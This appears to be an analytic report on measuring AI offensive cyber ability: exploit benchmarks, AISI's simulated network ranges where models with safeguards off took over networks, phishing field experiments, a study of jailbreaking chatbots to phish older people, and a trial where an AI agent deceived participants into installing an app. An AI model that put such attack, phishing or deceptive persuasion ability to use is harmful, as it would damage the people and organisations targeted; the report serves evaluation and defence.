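Either explanation could produce the whole gap. If GPT-6 Astra could exploit every exploitable flaw, but only 8 of the 20 recent ones were exploitable, it would score 40% on the recent ones without any contamination. The scores would look the same if all 20 were exploitable and the model succeeded on every flaw in its training data but on only about 40% of other flaws.

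The tests also differ in scoring and targets. The recent version counts only attacks that run the attacker's own code, and its targets include official releases of Chrome as well as V8 by itself. The original gives credit for partial progress, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol's fall from 78.5% to 5.5% look steeper than it should. The 300-turn limit also lowered Sol's score on the recent flaws, which rose to 11.5% with fewer limits. Partial credit can't explain GPT-6 Astra's gap, because its 100% on the original means it completed every step, but the harder targets might explain some of it.

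Researchers could separate the causes in two ways. Human experts could establish which of the 20 flaws are exploitable, so that the model's failures on those would count as real failures. Or researchers could compare a model's results on flaws published before and after its training data ended, choosing both sets by the same rules. Wang and colleagues did this for four models on CyberGym and found no statistically significant difference, but their groups of newer flaws were small. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the 142 newer ones. The margin of error on that 4.1-point difference is about 4 points, so the true difference could be anything from almost zero to about 8 points. They also tested 2025 models, so their results are weak evidence of what a 2026 model has memorised.

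*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The reports of the flaws appeared after the models' training data ended, which removed contamination, but the contracts were still a selected set because attackers had already exploited all 12. Given eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview exploited every contract in simulation. A model can therefore get a perfect score on flaws it hasn't seen if someone has already shown that all of them are exploitable. However, smart contracts are very different from browsers, and this result doesn't settle what happened with GPT-6 Astra.

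The 39% figure is the better guide to how a model would do on a future serious browser flaw, since nobody will have checked in advance that the flaw is exploitable. The 100% figure mainly means that the original ExploitBench is saturated. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* proposes changing the tasks in security benchmarks as the software people use changes, much as a consumer price index updates its basket of goods. OpenAI's recent set is a small step in that direction, but with 20 flaws it leaves wide margins of error, and it will become outdated as the original did.

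GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym should also be compared with a maximum below 100%, because the benchmark includes flaws that don't allow an attacker to run code. Its creators told Epoch AI that about 60–70% of the flaws do allow this. On that estimate, GPT-6 Astra exploited between 61% and 71% of the flaws it could have. The 42.4% isn't directly comparable with the spring results because OpenAI removed the time limit, although OpenAI says this made little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol ran under the same conditions, so the 12-point gain over that model is more informative.

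### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In June 2026 Epoch AI examined whether Mythos Preview deserved its reputation. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks test how well models build exploits. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. The two models had looked similar on older benchmarks partly because both scored close to the maximum.

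Epoch AI found no such clear gain in discovering flaws. The best models had saturated every public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch had to rely on results from companies that used the model. Together, 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic's programme for these companies included up to $100 million in free use of the model, and a large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

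In one small test, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already searched the code with several other AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview searched better than those tools. Curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so it may have had few flaws left to find. Other companies were more impressed with the model, and several reports praised its low number of false alarms. A model that can build an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real, so better exploitation may make discovery more useful even if the model doesn't find more flaws.

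In 2025, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 open-source projects without telling them what to look for. GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days (previously unknown flaws) and GPT-5 found 22. Four were the same, so the total was 25. This supports Epoch AI's view that models were already good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, although a count of successes doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed.

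The two abilities can also improve at different rates. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying flaws but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A company that tested only one ability could badly misjudge such a model. In practice, though, the two sometimes overlap. While working on the recent V8 flaws, GPT-6 Astra found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

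### How many flaws attackers use

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of security flaws, from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. By mid-November the total for the year had passed 100,000. That month, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, and that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

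It is harder to establish how much of the surge AI caused than VulnCheck's judgement suggests. Only 2.4–2.8% of the 2026 entries list an AI system as the finder. This is a minimum, because most entries don't list the tools people used.

The steady 1.4% could be falsely reassuring, because if it applies to each year's new entries, twice as many entries means about twice as many exploited flaws, or around 1,400 in the first 100,000 of 2026. Some flaws from late in the year will also not appear in attacks until later. But if cheap exploits had already led attackers to use many flaws they used to ignore, we would expect the share to have risen.

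Benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a flaw, while attack records show which flaws attackers have exploited, so the two can diverge for a long time. An exploit is worth building only if the attacker can reach and profit from people who use the software, and most recorded flaws may not meet that condition, however cheap exploits become. The benchmark flaws are mostly serious ones in widely used software, so a model that exploits 40% of them would not exploit 40% of all recorded flaws.

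Attacks have not clearly become faster either. Lbath and colleagues measured how long flaws took to go from public record to the US government's list of flaws with reliable evidence of an attack. Among flaws listed within 90 days, the typical delay was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only flaws recorded up to mid-July. In demonstrations, by contrast, Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits within hours of seeing a public fix. Attackers may not be using such models widely yet, or may be using them in ways the list doesn't capture. The delay was also short before these models existed, so it had little room to shrink. Even then, a company that took six months to install a patch was exposed for nearly all of that time.

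## Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks

Exploiting one flaw usually gets an attacker into one program or computer. The files they want are often on a different machine, so the attacker still has to work out which part of the network they are in, what they can reach from there and how to get further. Researchers test this longer process on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice.

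On a range, the model gets a final goal and has to choose the intermediate targets itself. The steps also depend on each other, and information the model finds in the third hour may not matter until the ninth. As a result, even a small error rate at each step can greatly reduce the chance of completing the attack. The table shows an invented attack of 32 equally hard steps, in which a model that fails any step cannot continue.

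| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Suppose the model that succeeds at 90% of steps notices when a step has failed and can retry it once. If the two attempts are independent, it succeeds at 99% of steps, and its chance of finishing rises from 3% to 72%. Recovering from errors can therefore matter as much as avoiding them, but a short puzzle hardly tests recovery.

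Ranges give researchers fewer results per token, though. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its first ranges, so ten attempts could use a billion. At the 2.5-million cap it uses for time horizons, a billion tokens would cover 400 attempts across dozens of tasks. Ranges also take months to build, and in May 2026 AISI had only two, too few to estimate time horizons. The human baselines for ranges are weaker as well. AISI timed experts on some of its narrow tasks, but for its first range it has published only an estimate of how long people would need.

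### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a shorter cyber range with an industrial control system. In both, the attacker starts with access to the network, and AISI built in a route to the goal.

| Model (up to 100 million tokens per attempt) | The Last Ones: completed | The Last Ones: average steps | Cooling Tower: completed |
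|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. If most attempts stop at the same hard step, a model that can get past it may go from no completions to several without a large change in its average.

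The April version got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of Cooling Tower, so its failure to complete the range is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model then completed the range three times. AISI concludes that a model can improve notably between releases without getting a new name.

That lesson is plausible, but ten attempts are too few to show the size of the improvement. If two models were equally good at The Last Ones, results as far apart as 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 would come up about a quarter of the time. So the table is weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview was better on that range than GPT-5.5 or its own earlier version. Completing Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, is somewhat better evidence of progress.

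AISI has even less data on the older models. Its averages for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from 15 runs up to 10 million tokens, but only five runs up to 100 million. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the token cap, so its completion rate might have been higher with a larger budget.

Neither range had defensive software or anyone trying to stop the attack, and the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, and couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

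### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to test AI models against better-defended networks. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine.

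The main change is that Zero Energy has no planted route. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, says the purpose is to test whether models can find and exploit a route by themselves. AISI told the models only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research area.

A network without a planted attack route is more realistic, but failures on it are harder to interpret. If every model fails, either the models are too weak or no such route exists. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures became informative only when other models succeeded on the same range.

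| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

AISI confirms that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which would have fitted within the cap on the earlier ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the run counts and medians, and dates the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, before the model's release.

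A model that solved Zero Energy on 78% of attempts would still get 12 out of 12 about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record over 12 runs doesn't mean it would never fail. The runs show that it is reliable on Zero Energy, but the larger uncertainty is how it would do on a different company's network. A hundred more runs on Zero Energy would do little to reduce that uncertainty.

The success rate rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. A single hard step that Astra could manage and Sol couldn't would be enough to produce that difference. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and that it can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. The Zero Energy results also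 can't be used to rank the Astra models against Mythos Preview, because AISI has so far published them only for OpenAI's models.

The Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. AISI takes this as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. That is probably right, but the earlier ranges had planted routes, so models had less need to do original research on them. Running the Astra models on The Last Ones, or Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, would help show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the test.

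### The limits of the Zero Energy result

The scores are for models with their cyber safeguards switched off. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk requests and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore good evidence about moving through a network but not about breaking in from outside. Zero Energy's starting point was closer to those of The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, which gave the attacker access by design. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately.

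Some other conditions probably made the range easier than a well-run company's network. Zorz reports that AISI turned off some Windows protections, including one that isolates login secrets, because they didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. The software also lacked fixes released from September 2026 onwards, and GPT-6.2 Astra was tested more than two months after that. Most importantly, nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion.

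The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. This could have helped the models by leaving less to search, or hindered them by leaving fewer ways in. AISI calls a network run entirely on a company's own machines unusual today, since most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins. The models also had no internet access or human help.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better agent software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. That is a fair description for networks like this one, but the models might do worse against a company with a security team.

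### Building time and solving time

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some news coverage wrongly implied that the model had done five months of human work in that time. AISI spent those five months designing, building and securing the range, so, as Thesis9 points out, the coverage was comparing the time taken to build the test with the time taken to pass it.

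The time AISI took to build the network doesn't show how long a person would take to attack it, just as the time taken to write a crossword doesn't show how long it takes to solve. Five months is about 800 working hours for one person, so the fastest run, at five hours, would be about 150 times as fast as the builders. If AISI had spent ten months building the same network, the figure would double to 300 without any change in the model. The five hours is also the best of 12 runs, and using the median of 15.4 hours lowers the figure from 150 to about 52.

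AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Measuring that uplift on Zero Energy would require people to attack the same network with the same goal, some with a model and some without. Timing even a few professional testers would give a baseline, but they would need the same accidental head start.

The costs give a rough idea of what such a baseline might show. At an assumed $150 an hour, $168 would pay a professional for a little over an hour. Few professionals could probably take over the research area that quickly, so the model is probably much cheaper than a person for this task. But the $168 covers only the use of the model, not the work AISI's staff did to set up the agent and give it a clear goal.

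### Irregular's scenarios

Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested two of the same models on CyScenarioBench, its set of ten multi-stage attack scenarios. The benchmark measures whether a model can plan an attack, adapt and recover from failures. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27%, compared with 59% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

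GPT-5.6 Sol also did much worse when it had to link steps than when it could complete them one at a time. It solved 94% of Irregular's short network-attack challenges on average, but only 27% of the scenarios. The scenarios may also contain harder individual steps, so linking them may not account for the whole drop.

GPT-6 Astra's weakness on the scenarios seems to be inconsistent success more than an inability to solve them. Its average success rate across the nine scenarios it solved at least once was about 66%, with each scenario weighted equally. The failures may matter little to an attacker who can try again, unless a failed attempt alerts the target.

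With only ten scenarios, the gain of 32 points is equivalent to about three scenarios going from never solved to always solved, so its exact size depends heavily on which scenarios Irregular included. But GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on both the scenarios, where it scored twice as high, and Zero Energy, where it got a perfect score and GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero. The scenarios are probably the better guide to the size of the gap, since they cover ten different situations.

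Irregular and AISI report different results for GPT-6 Astra on hardened targets, meaning systems strengthened against attack, but they tested different targets and there is no agreed standard for "hardened". Irregular found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Its tests include current software and devices with no planted flaws, on which GPT-6 Astra failed every challenge in the top difficulty level. AISI describes a hardened network that the model took over in every completed run. That network followed many good defensive practices but had a configuration mistake and some protections turned off. The two findings can both be true, and neither supports a general claim about hardened systems.

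### How the NCSC interpreted the result

The NCSC responded the day AISI published its findings. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that AI progress has changed the risk calculation for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC's main judgements, which are more guarded than its title. The NCSC says the result "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, but considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some proportion of British company networks, particularly those that don't meet government-backed security standards such as Cyber Essentials, which covers basic protections.

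The evidence supports that cautious wording. Zero Energy had stronger controls than The Last Ones, and many real companies have weaker ones, so a model that can take over the range could plausibly take over some of them. But nobody has measured what proportion, and real networks differ from the range in ways that could help either attackers or defenders. AISI went further on one point and said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

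The NCSC advises companies to install fixes on internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, and warns that a cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. It also says that attacks like the one on Zero Energy would probably be detectable. The range had no security team to detect attacks, so its results can't confirm this.

### What an active defender would change

The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy measure whether a model can reach its goal when nobody interferes. A test with a security team could also measure how long the model goes unnoticed, whether it keeps its access after the team starts responding, and how much each failed attempt sets it back.

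Speed would also matter more with a defender present. If a security team had noticed every intrusion on Zero Energy immediately and shut it out after 24 hours, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would still have reached the goal, but fewer than half of GPT-6 Astra's would have. Both models scored 100% without a defender. A team that shut out intrusions after four hours would have stopped all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. These figures assume that the models would have behaved the same way with a defender present. The models had no reason to work quickly or avoid detection in these tests, but might do either if AISI told them to.

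The result would depend on the defenders' skill as much as the model's. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on exercises in which human testers from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, attacked two organisations that run critical infrastructure. The testers gained high-level control of both networks. One security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, while the other noticed nothing. The same model could therefore fail against one company's defenders and succeed against another's, so a single score "with defenders" would mean little without a description of who they were and what they were monitoring.

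In April 2026 AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring, intrusion detection software on individual machines, and real-time response. Zero Energy has some of the automated protection, but no monitoring team and no people or AI responding to attacks. On Irregular's evasion challenges, which cover one part of the problem, GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Those challenges are short, separate tasks, so they don't show whether a model could stay hidden for the 15 hours that a typical solve of Zero Energy took.

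The most informative design would probably test the same model on the same range with no defender, with automated defences only, and with a human team. Comparing the model's success rate across the three conditions would show how much each kind of defence reduced it. Human attackers would also have to be tested under the same conditions to show whether a model is easier or harder for defenders to stop than a person.

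## Experiments on phishing, phone fraud and long conversations

The cyber ranges gave the model access to the network at the start. Real attackers often get that access by deceiving an employee, and a simulated network can't show how well a model would do that. Researchers have to test it on people, and these tests are harder to repeat than attacks on a network that can be reset, because someone who has fallen for one fake email may be more careful with the next.

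### What counts as success

The result of a social engineering test depends on whether researchers count clicks, entered passwords, replies or payments. A message that does well on one measure may do badly on another, as in this invented example:

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| People who receive it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who click | 300 | 120 |
| People who enter a password | 30 | 60 |

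By clicks, message A is 2.5 times as successful as message B. By passwords, B is twice as successful as A.

Most experiments end when someone clicks a link, because researchers can record a click without taking anything from the person. Some end earlier, such as *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), in which researchers asked people how suspicious AI-written emails looked because sending them to the people they targeted raised ethical concerns. Criminals care most about payment, but no ethics board would let researchers defraud people to measure it.

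Experiments also differ in which part of the job the AI does. There is the most evidence on message writing, including workplace trials with tens of thousands of employees. Fewer experiments have had the AI research each target and then counted real clicks. There is little evidence on live conversation, and the main study of long conversations analysed only 22 people. None of the main experiments had AI carry out a whole fraud, from choosing a target to receiving the money.

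### Equal click rates

Much of the debate about AI and phishing goes back to Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, which tested spear phishing (phishing tailored to a particular person) on 101 volunteers. The researchers recruited them in and around universities, offered each a $5 gift card or donation, and randomly assigned each to receive one of four kinds of email. The volunteers had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, but learned only afterwards that the emails were simulated phishing and that the researchers had recorded clicks.

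| Email | People who clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message | 3 of 26 | 11.5% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Written and sent by AI | 14 of 26 | 53.8% |
| AI, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56.0% |

The percentages and the expert group's counts come from the journal version, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026). The other counts are inferred from the percentages.

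With about 25 people per group, the margin of error on a rate of 54% is just under 20 points. The AI's 42-point lead over the generic message is too large to be due to chance. Its near-tie with the experts is much less certain, because the true difference could be up to about 28 points in either direction.

The AI also wrote an individual email to each person after searching the web for them, while the experts, who were the researchers themselves, wrote one message about a research opportunity that would suit almost anyone at a university. The AI therefore matched a good message for the whole group, which is easier than matching an expert who had studied each target.

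A formatting mistake further complicates the comparison. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered far more of the text than the researchers had intended. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with 5 of the other 13 (38%). Heiding and colleagues note that this gap could be due to chance. But if the mistake did attract clicks, the experts' message was weaker than its 54% click rate suggests, and the AI's may have been more effective.

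If the two rates really are equal, AI saves an expert labour but doesn't make the emails more persuasive. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves researching and writing individual emails for four people, which took about 34 minutes each. The AI did the same work for about four cents. Having a person check and correct the AI's work took 2 minutes 41 seconds per email and raised the click rate by two percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

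A novice who could only have copied a generic message might raise their success rate from 12% to 54% with the AI tool, as well as cutting costs. The experiment didn't include novices, so this assumes that they could set up the same tool, which took the researchers an estimated 260 hours to build.

The 34 minutes also applies to individual emails, while the experts' 54% applies to a text shared by 24 people. Even if the shared text took half an hour to write, that is little more than a minute per recipient. AI therefore saves the most time when the targets have too little in common for one message to suit them all.

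Some of the researchers had run a similar test on 112 people a year earlier, for *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023). Emails written by GPT-4 reached click rates of up to 44%, and emails that people wrote using psychological techniques reached up to 79%. AI caught up with experts in the later experiment mostly because the human rate fell by 25 points, while the AI's best rate rose by only about 10. The two experiments used different messages and volunteers, so the fall is probably weak evidence about human skill, and AI's catching up is less impressive than it looks.

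### The largest test of personalised emails

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, with 7,741 employees of a German university. The experiment was part of the university's compulsory security training. Staff knew a phishing exercise was coming but not when, and they did not individually consent. The university's administration and staff council approved the exercise.

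The researchers started with only email addresses. They ran small open-weight models on their own hardware to summarise what a web search found about each person and write an email tailored to that person. For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote emails to 100 randomly chosen people with an online presence, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Other staff received a generic email written either by a person or by AI.

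| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The 10.0% divides the clicks by the 3,310 emails sent. Dividing by the emails delivered, as the other rows do, gives 10.4%.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a press statement from the institute that led the research, calls the AI emails three times as effective as generic ones. But everyone who got a personalised email had information about them online, whereas most people who got a generic one did not. People with no public profile may use email less or may have left the university, which could explain some of the difference in clicks.

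The researchers had planned for this by sending generic emails to 600 people who did have information online. Their results allow a fairer comparison:

| Information online | Personalised by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None found | – | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among people with information online, the personalised emails had an average click rate of 10.4%, compared with 6.8% for the AI's generic email and 4.9% for the human one. The best estimate is therefore that personalisation increased clicks by 50–110%, depending on which generic email is the baseline, and not by the headline figure of nearly 200%. These estimates are rough, because each generic average comes from about 300 people and fewer than 20 clicks. The lead of 3.6 points over the AI's generic email has a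 margin of error of about 3 points, so personalisation by AI probably does increase clicks.

The human expert did far better than the AI, at 24.2% against about 10%. This gap is too large to be chance, although only 99 people received the expert's emails. The result could differ from the tie in the smaller experiment for at least two reasons. Here the expert wrote to each person individually, and the AI consisted of small models chosen partly for speed. In an informal trial, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the researchers' local models did. Neither experiment used a model from 2026, and a current one might well match the expert.

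### Other workplace trials

Two other trials tested messages that AI wrote without researching each recipient. For *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), researchers sent simulated lateral phishing, which appears to come from inside the organisation, to about 9,000 employees of a large American public university. They also recorded who entered data after clicking, which is closer to a real loss than a click, and asked 34 of those people why they did it. The AI's messages could match those written by people, according to Czybik and colleagues.

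Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, tested 36,699 employees of three organisations with conventional phishing messages, AI-written ones and ones containing QR codes. Czybik and colleagues report that click rates passed 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and that AI-written messages sometimes worked better than conventional ones.

The click rate of over 30% for a message with no personal details is three times the rate for personalised emails at the German university. The workplace, the subject of the message and the amount of warning evidently matter at least as much as whether AI wrote it. Click rates at one organisation therefore poorly predict those at another, and only comparisons within the same trial can show AI's effect.

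### What a click costs

People and AI differ more in cost than in success, so the most useful measure may be cost per click, the cost of an email divided by its click rate. The table compares individually written emails in the two experiments, with human time priced at the two wages Heiding and colleagues use, the American average of $34.55 an hour and a global average of $2.25.

| Experiment | Human, American wage | Human, global wage | AI |
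|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | $36 | $2.30 | $0.07 |
| Czybik and colleagues | $17 | $1.10 | $0.30 |

The first row assumes that individual emails would have done as well as the experts' shared text. On these figures, a click costs 4 to about 500 times less with AI. The low end matters because much fraud relies on cheap labour. Insiders at scam compounds in Southeast Asia told one research team that trafficked workers still cost less than access to AI models.

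Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* argues that automation cuts the cost of personalised phishing to that of mass mailing while maintaining or even raising its success rate. In the German experiment, the researchers paid about $120 to generate 4,010 emails, which supports the claim about cost. But the AI's emails got fewer than half as many clicks per person as the expert's, so the experiment doesn't support the claim about success.

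Profit is harder to estimate than cost, because nobody knows how many clicks lead to a payment. Heiding and colleagues use conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks, and assume $136 per successful fraud. They estimate that developing an AI phishing tool costs about $16,000. An attacker would recover that cost after about 2,800 targets at the highest conversion rate and about 46,000 at the lowest.

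These estimates also assume a click rate of 54%. At the 10% rate from the German university, with the other assumptions unchanged, the break-even point rises to about 16,000 targets at the highest conversion rate and about 69,000 at the middle one. At the lowest conversion rate, each email would cost slightly more than it earned, so the attacker would never break even. The paper's headline claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable is therefore much less certain than its finding that AI saves time.

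### How much personal detail helps

A click rate doesn't show whether an AI-tailored email failed because the research was wrong or because the writing was poor. Heiding and colleagues checked the research directly. They judged 88% of the AI's profiles accurate and useful, while 4% described the wrong person. The volunteers had made this easier by stating their university and field when they signed up. At the German university, the researchers had only email addresses and found public information for about half the staff.

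People with the most information online clicked on 6.3% of the AI's personalised emails, about half the rate of the other two groups. Czybik and colleagues found that the model's emails to these people kept fewer specific details from their profiles and were less closely related to their actual work, which may explain part of the difference. But people with large public profiles may also be more wary of unexpected email, and the human expert's results aren't broken down by how much information people had online, so the cause is uncertain.

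In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) removed the research step by asking 180 American workers to describe their own jobs, a colleague and a project. They gave GPT-4o different amounts of this information to write the emails. Each participant rated eight emails, two at each of four levels of detail, and said what they would do with them. All the participants knew the emails were simulated phishing.

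Each extra level of detail raised the average rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds that people said they would click by 28%. Over the three steps from the lowest level to the highest, that adds about 7 points and roughly doubles the odds. For example, if 20% of people said they would click at the lowest level, about 34% would say so at the highest. Details that fitted a person's work made a message more convincing, while wrong or vague ones made people suspicious.

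This experiment isolates the effect of detail better than the field tests do, because the same people judged every level of detail and had supplied the facts themselves. But people who know that an email is fake can only guess how they would have responded to a real one, so the absolute rates shouldn't be compared with real click rates, and the researchers don't compare them.

### Older volunteers

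Older people lose a lot of money to fraud, but most experiments recruit students or employees. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test 108 older people in California who had volunteered for a study of email behaviour. Each received one to three AI-written emails over a few days, and 12 people clicked.

That is 11% of the people but only 4.5% of the 268 emails. Neither figure shows that older people are harder to fool than the volunteers in the 2024 experiment, because those volunteers received one email each, usually a personalised one. The test shows that some older people will click on a message written by a public chatbot, but it can't measure uplift because it had no human-written or generic emails for comparison.

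The results by model are even weaker evidence:

| Model family | Emails | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 91 | 8 |
| Grok | 83 | 3 |
| Claude | 22 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 |
| GPT | 33 | 0 |

These results don't show that Meta's models are the most persuasive, because the models wrote different messages and no clicks on 40 emails is compatible with a true click rate of up to about 9%. The counts by model add up to 269 emails, one more than the stated total.

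Heiding and Lermen describe the people who clicked as "compromised", which is too strong. Clicking took them to a page that explained the study, so nobody knows how many would have gone on to give away money. People can also be deceived without losing money. One of those who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently tried to make a payment in a real scam, but his bank declined it.

### A week of conversation

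In romance-baiting, a criminal spends weeks befriending or courting someone online, then steers them towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could build the trust this fraud depends on.

Researchers told participants that they would chat with two people over seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was actually an AI agent based mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An ethics board approved the deception, the conversations stayed platonic, and the researchers monitored them for signs of distress. Of the 32 people who started, 10 dropped out, leaving 22. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

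| Outcome | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Installed the app | 46% | 18% |
| Share of participants' messages | 70–80% | 20–30% |

On questionnaires, participants also reported trusting the AI more (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and feelings of connection, but it was not statistically significant on the scales for reliability and for trust in online relationships.

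The app result is less certain than it looks from the percentages, because only 10 of the 22 participants installed the AI's app and 4 installed the human's. Each participant dealt with both the AI and the human, so the proper test looks only at those who installed one app but not the other. By the usual standard, the difference is significant only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but don't say how many people installed both. The human also recommended a different kind of app, a puzzle game rather than the AI's productivity tool, so some participants may have preferred one of the apps.

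The human partners' skill matters as much as the sample size. They came from a university and had six hours of training, whereas real scammers may have months of practice. The researchers acknowledge that professionals would probably do better. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that an AI can hold a stranger's trust for a week, but weaker evidence that it would outperform a real scammer.

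Participants praised the AI for listening and taking an interest in them. Its advantage may therefore have come largely from attention, which a machine can easily give but a person managing dozens of conversations would struggle to. If so, AI's effects on labour costs and persuasion aren't fully separate in long conversations, because the attention that makes it persuasive is also part of the labour it saves.

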